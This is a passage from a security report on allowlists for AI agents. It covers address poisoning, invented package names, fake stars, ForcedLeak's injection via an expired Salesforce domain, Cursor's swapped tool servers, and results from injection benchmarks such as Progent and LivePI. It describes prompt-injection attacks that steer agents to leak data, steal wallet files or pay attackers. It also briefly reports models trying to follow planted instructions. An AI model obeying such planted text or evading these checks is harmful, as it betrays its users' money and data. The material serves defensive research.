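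VnExpress' *Ví tiền số ngủ đông 11 năm thoát cú 'hack hụt'* (November 2026) reported a failed attempt to steal $4.6 million from a wallet that had been dormant for 11 years. A lookalike address appeared immediately after the owner made a test transfer.

A successful test payment shows that the money reached the address the user entered. It also makes that address public, so an attacker can create a lookalike and place it in the user's transaction history. A user who then copies the "tested" address from the history may pick the lookalike by mistake. The test protects the main payment only if the user copies the address from the original source again, such as the supplier's contract, and not from the history.

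### Do agents fall for it?

Address poisoning can fool an agent even if it copies all 40 digits correctly, because it may copy them from the wrong line of the transaction history. Suppose one of the office agent's suppliers wants payment in stablecoins, and the manager says to pay "the same address as last time". If the model searches the history for the most recent payment of the right amount, a counterfeit transfer may fit that description better than the genuine one.

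There is little evidence on how agents behave. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempt the same ten tasks operating a cryptocurrency wallet, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained a trap. In one, both models ignored a spoofed invoice carrying a poisoned address. In another, documentation recommended a fake bridge (a bridge is a service for moving money between blockchains), and both models proposed sending money to it.

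A model may notice that an invoice is suspicious, but a deposit to a fake bridge looks exactly like a deposit to a real one. Ghosh's guard and a plain allowlist both refused the deposit because they didn't depend on recognising the fraud. Ghosh concedes, though, that an allowlist's protection against fake bridges depends on how good the list is.

The trial is weak evidence of how often agents would pay a poisoned address. Ghosh showed the invoice once to each of two models from the same company. Ghosh had also told them, truthfully, that they were on a research test chain, which may have made them more careful. Haiku reported trying to follow two of the other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the attempts. Because the trial used an invoice in a document rather than an entry in a payment history, it didn't test whether a model asked to repeat an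 earlier payment would pick a planted entry.

Ghosh also used Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer that approved or refused payments someone else had proposed. It saw the user's task and the details of each transaction, with known addresses labelled. It stopped three of five payments to a lookalike address. Showing it a simulation of each payment made no difference, as one would expect, since a simulation shows which address receives the money but not who owns it. A fixed list of approved recipients stopped all five. Five cases are too few to estimate the reviewer's error rate, but the list requires an exact match, so it rejects any address that differs from an approved one by even one digit.

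Some agents keep notes that carry over from one session to the next, and this memory can become a second, unofficial allowlist. Suppose a hijacked office agent writes down that the courier has a new payment address. In a later session, the agent may treat the note as established fact, with nothing to show that the address came from a stranger's email. The false address needn't resemble the real one, because the note lists it under the courier's name, and even comparing all 40 digits against the note would find a perfect match. Ghosh's trial doesn't measure how likely this is, because none of its six traps was in the agent's memory. The risk still follows from the design, and the firm can avoid it by never letting the agent take a payment address from its own notes.

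An agent also depends on the program that supplies the history. Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet, gets its users' histories from outside servers. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes how a malicious server replaced a pending payment with one that paid the attacker. When the owner tried to raise the fee on what looked like their own payment, they signed the attacker's version. Two users reported the problem, and one of them lost money. Electrum's developers fixed the problem on 24 October 2026 by having the wallet verify signatures. The attack didn't use a lookalike entry from a stranger, but the victim likewise assumed that a payment shown in the wallet must be one they had made.

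### Defences in the wallet

CyLab and Etherscan both tell users to verify the whole address before sending money. The arithmetic above shows why this advice is sound, but following it means doing a tedious job perfectly. Typing the address instead of copying it is no better. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 transfers, worth $5.5 million in total, that had apparently gone to mistyped addresses, most of which differed from the right address by a single typing error. Software should make the comparison, but it needs a trusted copy of the address to compare with.

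A wallet can warn the user even without a trusted copy. Etherscan shows a reminder when someone copies an address from a suspicious transfer, and it highlights matching addresses so that a lookalike stands out. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that wallets ask users to confirm any payment to a suspected lookalike.

Users approve nearly all the routine prompts that coding agents show them, so another prompt may seem futile. This one would appear very rarely, though. Among *n* honest addresses, the chance that some two share the first three and last four digits is about

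1 − e^(−*n*²/(2 × 16⁷)).

This probability is less than one in four million for a firm with eleven suppliers, and it reaches one half only after the firm has dealt with about 19,000 addresses. Almost every such warning would therefore be about a real attack. When an agent makes the payment, the software could refuse it and refer it to a person.

Wallets can also hide planted transfers so that users don't copy addresses from them. Zero-value transfers are easy to spot, and most of the record-browsing sites that Tsuchiya and colleagues examined hid them by default. Tiny transfers are harder to filter because some are genuine. Christin says that a wallet company would have to be "nearly perfect", since users get angry when legitimate transactions disappear. The researchers' own detector also had trouble telling genuine transfers from planted ones. In more than half of the 164 lookalikes it missed,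 the user had made a harmless transfer that resembled a planted one, such as an empty test payment.

Such a filter works like a denylist. If it hides transfers below a set amount, attackers can send slightly more, and some planted transfers in the study were already worth almost $10. A filter on transfers may also miss other places where addresses appear. Blockaid's *Address poisoning the growing threat draining millions from crypto users* reports a campaign against users of Safe{Wallet}, which lets one wallet own another. Attackers used this feature to create about 15,000 lookalike wallets and make them appear directly on victims' wallet screens.

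Those who run the currencies could do more, but they have reasons to hesitate. The developers of a widely used code library for tokens chose not to block zero-value transfers made without the sender's consent, because existing software relies on them. The company behind USDT froze the attacker's address within an hour of the $20 million theft, before the attacker could move the money. Freezing an address works only where a company controls the currency and learns of the theft quickly.

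Name services replace the string of digits with a readable name, as domain names do for websites. Users would no longer need to compare digits, but they would have to trust whoever controls the name and the service that looks it up. Attackers can register similar names or take over expired ones, as they do with domain names.

In *Схема с ATOM и Web3-доменом. Что известно о новом виде мошенничества*, Antipov (2026) reports a fraud that used a readable name in place of a wallet address. The swindler insisted that the target use a particular wallet to send ATOM, a cryptocurrency. Because that wallet supported readable names, the swindler could substitute the recipient's address without the sender noticing. An address linked to the scheme had received more than 22,000 ATOM over several months.

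### Saved contacts

The most common advice is to save trusted addresses in the wallet's address book and pay only those. This turns the unofficial allowlist into a real one. Merkle Science's *Exploring the Nuances of Address Poisoning* points out that an attacker who plants transfers cannot change a saved contact. Once the courier's address is saved, lookalikes in the history do not affect payments to the courier.

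The danger then shifts to when addresses are saved. If a manager fills the address book by copying from a poisoned history, the attacker's address is saved under the courier's name, and the wallet will then confirm that each payment to it matches a trusted contact.

Suppose the manager will pay the courier *n* times and has a probability *q* of copying the wrong address whenever they consult the history. If they copy the address from the history for every payment, they misdirect *nq* payments on average. If they copy it once into the address book, there is a probability *q* that all *n* payments go to the wrong address, which also averages *nq* unless somebody notices the error sooner. Saving the address therefore doesn't reduce the average number of misdirected payments if the manager takes no more care than before.

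Saving a supplier's address helps because the firm only has to check it once. Phoning the supplier to read out 40 digits is impractical before every payment but reasonable for a single check. A waiting period before the first payment to a new contact would leave time for that call. The best time to save the address is before the first payment, from a document the supplier has confirmed, because the attacker has not yet seen the firm pay that supplier and so has had no cue to plant a lookalike.

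A correct entry can still be unsafe. *Lost in Blockchain Address Misuse* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues) examines two mistakes that don't involve lookalike addresses. Some users sent money to addresses whose private keys had become public, so anyone could take it. Others treated an address as if it held a program when it didn't. The researchers found 65,340 high-risk cases, with losses equivalent to more than $574.8 million, several times the confirmed losses from address poisoning. Comparing digits would not have prevented any of them, so the call to the supplier should also confirm that the supplier still controls the address.

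An agent can use saved contacts more safely than a person can if the model never handles the addresses. The office agent would name a supplier and an amount, and ordinary software would look up the supplier's address in a book that the agent can't edit. A planted transfer would have no effect on the payment, because neither the model nor the software would use the transaction history. If a supplier wrote with a new address, the agent could pass the message on, but a person would have to confirm the address with the supplier and change the entry.

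## Lookalike names, expired domains and tools changed after approval

A saved payment address protects the firm only while it still belongs to the courier, and lists of approved websites, software packages and tools have the same limit. The list stores a name, but the person who approved it was judging the company or program behind that name. A check that only compares names cannot detect when a name no longer leads to what that person approved.

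Suppose someone decides to trust a particular thing *x*, such as the courier's website, and puts its name *n* on the list. Let ref(*n*, *t*) be whatever that name leads to at time *t*. The entry does what its author intended only while

ref(*n*, *t*) = *x*.

The condition fails from the first day if *n* is a lookalike, and later if the domain gets a new owner, as with the courier's lapsed address in the first section, or if someone rewrites the tool.

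### Lookalike domains, packages and tools

An allowlist that requires an exact match rejects a lookalike domain, because changing even one letter makes a different name. The attacker needs someone to approve the lookalike, and a hijacked agent can request that approval mid-task. A manager who sees a courier's name followed by "-tracking" may well click "always allow". The courier doesn't control that domain, since anyone can register a name that contains somebody else's.

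Software packages are more exposed, because few lists name them individually. A programmer usually approves the install command or the package registry, and the agent fills in the package's name. Attackers have long published malicious packages under names one typing error away from popular ones. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, cite more than 1,200 documented cases of this and similar tricks over six years. Such packages are easy to publish because neither npm nor PyPI, the main registry for Python, reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

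Tool servers also have a public registry, where anyone can publish a server under a name that other people's software looks up during installation. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026 and found that the registry largely lacked the protections older registries have built up, such as signatures and automated malware checks. *ETDI* (2025) calls passing off a malicious tool as a trusted one "tool squatting".

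### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package nobody has published. An attacker can ask a model programming questions, note the package names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. The next programmer or agent given the same suggestion then installs the malware.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, collected the package names from install commands, and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries' lists of January 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of their package names and the open-source models invented 21.7%. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

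An attacker needs an invented name that will come up again. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

Churilov gave the same set of prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, no longer stood out from the others. The two studies' figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Churilov took the names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models to list them. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some of them tiny, invented 24.7% of their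 Python packages. Letting the models look up relevant text first reduced this to 11.5%.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found instead that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. But shared mistakes are easier to find in a larger sample, and Churilov collected almost 200,000 answers, while the newer models in *WildCode Revisited* used only 403 different Python modules between them.

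Attackers don't seem to have exploited most of these names. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for six months. In that time, someone registered a package under about 1% of the names on it, and under about 1% of a comparison group of names that had stayed private. The groups were so small that only a large effect of publication would have been detectable. At least one of the new packages contained malware, and registries had removed malware published under at least 23 other names that the models suggested.

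People install packages under names that AI models invented. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it got 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people were misled.

An agent could check that a package exists before installing it, and *PackMonitor* (2026) goes further by monitoring package names as the model writes them, to try to eliminate invented ones. Spracklen and colleagues point out that any check against the registry fails once an attacker has published a package under the invented name. An allowlist of individual packages avoids this problem if the firm fills it with packages its programmers already use, because an invented name won't match even if an attacker has registered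 it. But someone has to approve each package the agent requests for the first time, and that person may have nothing to go on except how popular the package looks.

### Stars, downloads and rankings

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and programmers often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a month of one another.

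The search found six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had apparently bought or traded for them. In July 2024, these projects made up 16.66% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars. No outsider can prove that a given star is fake, but about 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most seem to have been short-lived malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake.

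Fake stars seldom bring a project wide adoption. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's Trending page, which suggests that its ranking is harder to manipulate than the star count, and only 229 had packages in a registry. The effect on genuine interest lasted less than two months. But an attacker can get a tool onto an allowlist without wide adoption if one person glances at the star count and clicks "always allow".

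Even genuine popularity is weak evidence of safety. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 tool servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. After adjusting for code size, age and other factors, servers with more stars had somewhat lower odds of a serious finding. A manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings, and that error rate could hide a stronger relationship. Download counts have the same problem. Anyone who looked up Lanyado's test package would have seen 30,000 downloads.

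### ForcedLeak: a domain that expired

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. In September 2025, Noma Security described a flaw in the platform called ForcedLeak, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

The attack began with a web form where visitors to a company's website can submit their details as possible customers. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the new contact, the agent read the instructions, looked up other customers' details, and produced an image link with those details in its address. Loading the image sent the details to the site named in the link.

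Salesforce did have an allowlist of sites for such content. Noma says the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the list, in a report that *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) quotes at length. The list could be bypassed because it included my-salesforce-cms.com. That domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). The buyer would have inherited the trust Salesforce had placed in the previous owner.

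Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce re-registered the domain, and from 8 September its agents could send output only to addresses on a list called Trusted URLs. In the statements quoted by Martin and The Hacker News, Salesforce describes this restriction but doesn't mention the lapsed domain, so the account of the lapse comes from Noma.

Registering the domain again closed that hole. The restriction blocks many other addresses an attacker might use, but it relies on another list of domains, any of which can also expire. The list also takes work to maintain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add every outside site their agents link to, including feedback forms and help pages, or the links would stop working. Each entry applies across the customer's whole Salesforce system, so a lapsed domain added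 for one agent would be trusted everywhere in it.

### Cursor: a tool server that changed

Cursor asked for approval the first time it detected a tool server entry in a project's settings. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor then saved only the entry's name, not the command that starts the server.

An attacker who could change a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the replacement every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136*, the official record, rates the severity at 7.2 and classes the attack as requiring high privileges. Someone who already works on the project has those privileges, and so does anyone who takes over that person's account.

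Charikov and colleagues at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests confirmed the fix. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt, so Cursor doesn't have to determine which changes are harmless. Software easily gets that kind of decision wrong, as the misread commands described earlier show.

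A new prompt is useful only if it shows what has changed. Cursor's prompt could hide the change, much as VS Code's installation dialog did. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) records that in Cursor versions up to 1.7.28, a specially made installation link could hide the command from a user deciding whether to accept a server.

Cursor's fix also covers only the project file. If the command in that file fetches the newest version of a package, the program it starts can change completely while the file stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool servers, lists several such changes. The server's owner may replace a tool's description after a security review, move the service to another machine, or add a back door without altering how the tool is called. An attacker may also compromise other software the server depends on.

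### How often tools change

The work of re-approving tools after every change depends on how often they change. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same names while changing a description or destination. Many of these changes may only be reworded descriptions.

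The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same registry name are more worrying. Some had probably just changed hosting companies, but the registry doesn't notify users of the move, and its data doesn't show whether the owner changed too. The registry also keeps no record of what the tools accept or do, so Kraishan could not measure changes to them.

A small share of servers makes most of the changes. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for almost 89 days. Only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions, and the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Kraishan's much higher figures cover a longer period, leave out servers with a single version, and include changes to packages and addresses. Requiring approval after each change would therefore rarely interrupt users of most servers, but users of the most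 frequently changed ones would be prompted often.

### What the repairs cost

| Repair | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost when software updates often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | Lookalikes and overly broad entries | A change behind the same name | None, unless the entry includes a version number |
| Fingerprint of the approved content | Any change to what the fingerprint covers | Changes elsewhere, such as on a remote server | A new approval for every changed release |
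| Publisher's signature | Releases from anyone without the publisher's key | A hostile publisher or a stolen key | Very little once the publisher signs releases |
| New approval when a tool can do more | New options and wider limits | New behaviour with the same options | A prompt for some releases |
| Monitoring of domain ownership | Expired and transferred domains | Harmful changes by the same owner | None, but the work grows with the number of domains |

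An exact identifier matches only one thing. Glean, which makes an AI assistant for companies, lets administrators trust either the exact link that a tool returned or every link on the same domain. The exact option is safer because an agent can't add private data to the end of the address, but it blocks harmless links that differ by one parameter. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix that nobody else may publish under. Four of the 104 names that every one of Churilov's models invented fall under such a prefix, so an attacker can't register them.

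A fingerprint ties the entry to the approved content by storing its hash, as Torassa's firewall does with its policy file. The difficulty is that most changes are legitimate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, measured the cost on 604 releases of 39 tool servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. They counted how many new approvals of existing tools each rule would have required:

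- 2,004 if any change to a tool's description or accepted inputs requires one
- 1,197 if only changes to the accepted inputs do
- 617 if only changes that would break existing uses do
- 645 under their own rule, which asks when a tool may accept something new

The rule with the fewest prompts flags the wrong changes because it looks only for breakage. In one of the releases, a server that runs commands for agents gained an option to choose which shell runs them. Every old request still worked, so the rule would not have triggered a prompt, although the owner's restrictions on commands might no longer hold in a different shell. Across the sample, the rule would have silently accepted 412 changes that let a tool take new inputs. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of these affected something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

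Their own rule compares inputs. For each option *a*, let *V*ₐ be the set of values the approved version accepts and *V*′ₐ the set the new version accepts, counting "left out" as a value. The approval carries over only if

*V*′ₐ ⊆ *V*ₐ for every option *a*.

Adding a new option breaks the condition, because the old version of the tool accepted only calls without it. If some options restrict others, comparing them one at a time isn't enough, so the software asks the user. The rule is easy to get slightly wrong. In a test with 330 changes that widened a tool's powers, an earlier version of the rule let 27 through without asking.

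Fewer harmless prompts should also make a dangerous change easier to notice. About one prompt in 26 would have concerned one of the 76 important changes with a fingerprint of the whole definition, compared with about one in eight or nine with the rule that compares inputs. Every rule would also have triggered prompts for 907 newly added tools, so the real difference is smaller.

The burden depends heavily on the server. Popular servers from outside developers account for 1,895 of the 2,004 approvals in the strictest case, which is more than eight per update. The official reference servers would have needed about one approval for every three updates. A program could reduce interruptions by showing all the changes in a release together, but a long list is also easier to approve without reading.

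Few products do any of this for tool definitions. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight programs and security scanners and saw none request approval again when a tool began to accept more inputs, though they couldn't determine whether two of them did. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same.

Refusing updates until someone has reviewed them also delays fixes for flaws. For example, someone who had held Claude Code at an old version would have missed the automatic fix for its read-only check. Firms can reduce the delay by reviewing security fixes first, but only if the publisher says which releases contain them, and Cursor did not do so in its notes for version 1.3.

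Signatures avoid most of this work. The publisher signs each release with a private key, and the user's software checks the signature against a public key stored with the entry. Updates then go through without a prompt as long as the same publisher signs them. This would stop a stranger who takes over a lapsed name without the key, but not a publisher who turns hostile or sells the project along with its key. Attackers have also signed malware with valid keys. ETDI proposes to strengthen tool definitions with OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs access. Any such scheme needs publishers to take part, and few in the tool-server registry have the means to do so yet.

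Monitoring a domain takes the same effort however often software changes. A program can check the public registration record each day and warn if the domain is about to expire or its details change. Salesforce could have paid a small renewal fee to keep its domain, or removed the domain's allowlist entry. Monitoring someone else's domain is less reliable, because the record may hide the owner's name and won't change if an attacker breaks into the courier's web server. The padlock in a browser doesn't help either, since a domain's new owner can obtain a valid certificate for it. For tool servers, a program could similarly warn when the service moves to another host. If services move at Kraishan's rate of 4.2% over about a year, these warnings would rarely interrupt anyone.

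A tool's behaviour can also change while its name, version and definition stay the same. In *SchemaCaps*, such a change defeated every rule in the comparison. *ProbeID* (2026) tries to detect these changes by periodically sending a tool the same test requests and comparing the answers. In an experiment where a tool turned hostile after approval, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

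However, seven tools in the same study began to give different answers although their recorded versions had not changed. One of them reports current conditions, so its answers are supposed to change. A check strict enough to catch every hostile tool would probably also block tools like that one. The firm can avoid the problem for tools that run on its own computers by keeping a fixed copy of the program. If a tool runs on someone else's computers, the firm has no program to fingerprint and can only limit what the agent sends to the tool.

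## How much allowlists help in tests on agents

To measure how much an accurate allowlist protects an agent, researchers give the agent ordinary tasks and plant instructions in the material it reads. They record the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes. Neither measure means much alone, because an empty allowlist stops every attack but also every task.

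Aljumaily and colleagues count 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, a common test suite that simulates banking, travel, messaging and office accounts. In each attack case, a tool returns text containing the attacker's instructions, and the suite records whether the agent carries them out.

### Progent: an allowlist for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that creates a new allowlist for each task. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as a recipient or an amount. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match text against a pattern. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It then sends the agent an error message with a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can continue that task.

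Suppose the manager asks the office agent to pay the courier's October invoice. Progent could restrict the payment tool to paying the courier no more than the amount due. The firm's standing list would also permit payments to the other ten suppliers.

People can write rules that apply to every task, such as a company's ban on a sensitive tool. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, before the agent has read anything else. The rules for a single task cannot override the ones that apply to every task.

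In the main tests, the agent and the rule writer both ran on GPT-4o, an older model that is easy to hijack. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On Agent Security Bench, another test suite, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules from people who knew which tools to trust stopped all the attacks.

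The conditions on arguments matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and removes the others. The simpler defence stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work. If a task involves sending one email, it must either remove the email tool or let a hijacked agent write to anyone.

Progent helps less with models that already resist injection well. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. These figures also leave out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Progent can't stop attacks like these, which stay within what the task requires.

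### When a model updates the rules

Rules based on the request alone can be too narrow. "Go through the mail and pay whatever is due" doesn't specify a payee, so the office agent can't finish the job unless something adds payees after the agent has read the mail. Those payees would come from an inbox that contains both the genuine bills and the attacker's fake one.

Progent lets the rule-writing model propose changes after a tool call. The model first decides whether a change might be needed, without seeing what the tool returned, and reads the result only if the answer is yes. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the current rules *P* permit, and let *P*′ be the proposed rules. An SMT solver, a program that can prove or refute logical statements, checks whether

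*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A change to the rules takes effect at once if it only removes permissions, but needs approval if it would permit something the old rules did not. Planted text may fool the rule writer, but it can't widen the list without that approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed it.

The 1.0% figure depended on the rule writer's own judgement rather than on this guarantee, because Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically to imitate a careless user. When they kept the initial rules fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Updating the rules did better, presumably because most changes tighten them as the agent learns details such as the right recipient. Refusing every expansion lowered the success rate slightly further.

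Human review reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the test assumed a reviewer who never allowed payments to just anyone and always rejected an attacker's address. Claude Code users, who approve nearly all permission requests, may not be so careful.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the rule writer. Some of the text they planted told it to permit the tools the attack needed, and an automated system searched for more effective wordings. With automatic approval still on, these attacks raised the success rate only marginally. This is encouraging, but defences that did well in their own tests have often been bypassed later. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

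An attacker can also do damage by making rules too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines SED, a defence that learns rules from past attacks and applies them to later tasks. An attacker who cannot edit those rules can still hide an instruction in something the agent reads and lead SED to learn a rule that blocks harmless work. Not every attack on SED's learning succeeds. SED can also learn such rules without an attacker, by mistaking harmless behaviour for harm. Progent's solver would also accept a needlessly strict change, because the change removes permissions, but the effect would end with the task.

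### From a list of tools to rules for one task

Aljumaily and colleagues tested several checks on the same attacks, so their results show how much each refinement adds. The loosest check was a plain allowlist of tools. Two others also examined the arguments in tool calls, one with simple tests and one with tests hardened against tricks such as disguised addresses. The strictest allowed only what the current task required and restricted where confidential data could go. For each check, they ran 156 attack episodes across 13 tasks on each of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

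| Check | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Simulated model that always obeys the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 33 | 100% |
| Allowlist of tools | 42% | 67% | 27 | 92% |
| Simple argument tests | 10% | 21% | 18 | 92% |
| Hardened argument tests | 9% | 22% | 6 | 62% |
| Rules for the task | 1.3% | 7.7% | 1 | 23% |

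The plain allowlist still let through most of the attacks on the larger model, because an attack can use a tool that the task needs. Hardening the checks on tool arguments made a large difference against the 33 variants, which changed how addresses and commands were written, but almost none in the tests with real models, where the planted instructions did not vary in this way. A firm that tests its list only with standard attacks could miss the matching errors that a determined attacker would look for.

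The strictest check let through 14 attacks across the two models, all from one task in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent had permission to write. The larger model completed 99% of its legitimate tasks with or without the check, and the smaller one improved from 50% to 71% because the check blocked mistakes the model made on its own.

An allowlist was not always the best defence. Aljumaily and colleagues also tried marking untrusted text and having the same model look for injections in it. This stopped every attack on the larger model, but 10% of attacks still succeeded against the smaller one. Combining it with the strictest check stopped every attack on both models, but the smaller one then completed only 44% of its legitimate tasks.

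The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which the model obeys every planted instruction and the attacker tries every attack in the collection. The strictest check prevented all the severe actions, such as changing a machine's settings. But the simulation did not let attackers tamper with the check, its rules, the tools or the approval process, or send data through hidden channels. The strictest check also used the same definition of a permitted action as the program that scored the attacks, so its low rates are partly a result of how the test was designed.

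### When more entries mean more attacks

Adding an entry to an allowlist can never make it stricter, so whether an allowlist improves security depends on what it replaces. In the tests above, the allowlist replaced unrestricted access, but in everyday use it often replaces an approval prompt.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, measured the effect of that second kind of change. They altered some skills to make the agent do harm. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. They ran Claude Code without a guard, with a built-in setting that asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and with that setting plus an allowlist. The allowlist had seven entries that the test tasks often needed, including ones for an interpreter and reading files.

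| Model | Measure | No guard | Confirmations | Confirmations and allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Attack success | 48.2% | 12.2% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5 | Task score | 81 | 65 | 81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attack success | 48.1% | 11.8% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Task score | 76 | 57 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | Attack success | 58.8% | 13.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Task score | 73 | 36 | 70 |

(The task score, out of 100, measures how well the agent completed the user's original task while a malicious skill was loaded.)

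Seven allowlist entries removed nearly all the protection and restored nearly all the lost work. The GLM-5 figures are averages over ten runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The interpreter is the most obvious cause, and many Claude Code users have approved similar rules. Yang and colleagues chose the entries to reduce interruptions and warn against treating the list as a stronger security policy.

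The experiment probably overstates how much protection a typical user would lose, though. A canned reply answered the prompts, so the 12.2% does not measure how many attacks a person would have stopped. Someone who approves almost every prompt gets little protection from them, and so loses less by adding entries to the allowlist.

### Defences that permit by default

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, under more realistic conditions. The agent ran on a real server with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The 169 attacks included attempts to steal wallet files, turn off the firewall and forward a summary of the inbox. Without the added defence, attack success rates ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five models followed every malicious message in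 a group chat, at least partly because OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model in the same form as the user's own.

The defence combines a filter that looks for suspicious phrases with a policy layer that checks each tool call before it runs. The policy layer checks the tool, its arguments and whether the agent has already handled sensitive material, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If none match, the call goes ahead, so the defence is closer to a denylist with an approval gate than to an allowlist.

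With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the policy layer held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues counted attacks held for review as stopped, so the 0% figure depends on the reviewer refusing them. They also wrote seven of the rules specifically for resources that their attacks targeted, such as wallet keys and firewall settings, and they do not claim general protection.

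People who write denylists for real projects can't foresee the attacks. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined 1,709 command denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, and changing permissions or ownership. If a list blocked any command that performs an operation, they assumed that its author wanted to prevent the operation itself. They then looked for commands on a standard Linux machine that had the same effect but weren't on the list.

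A language model suggested candidates from the commands' manuals. The researchers' software ran each one in a sandbox on specially marked files and kept it only if the expected effect occurred. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the denylists meant to block it missed at least one command. On average, a list meant to prevent file reading needed 217 more entries, and one meant to prevent deletion needed 54 more. The lists tended to omit commands that are less popular or can perform several operations. Chen and Lin suggest that list writers leave out the latter deliberately, because those commands also have harmless uses.

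The true gaps may be wider, since the model probably did not list every command and the study leaves out network access. But some authors may only have wanted to prevent a common accident, and blocking the usual command is enough for that.

The study did not test allowlists, but an allowlist blocks every command that isn't on it, so its writer doesn't need to know about those 217 commands to block them. Versatile commands are a problem for both allowlists and denylists.

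### Tests of faulty lists

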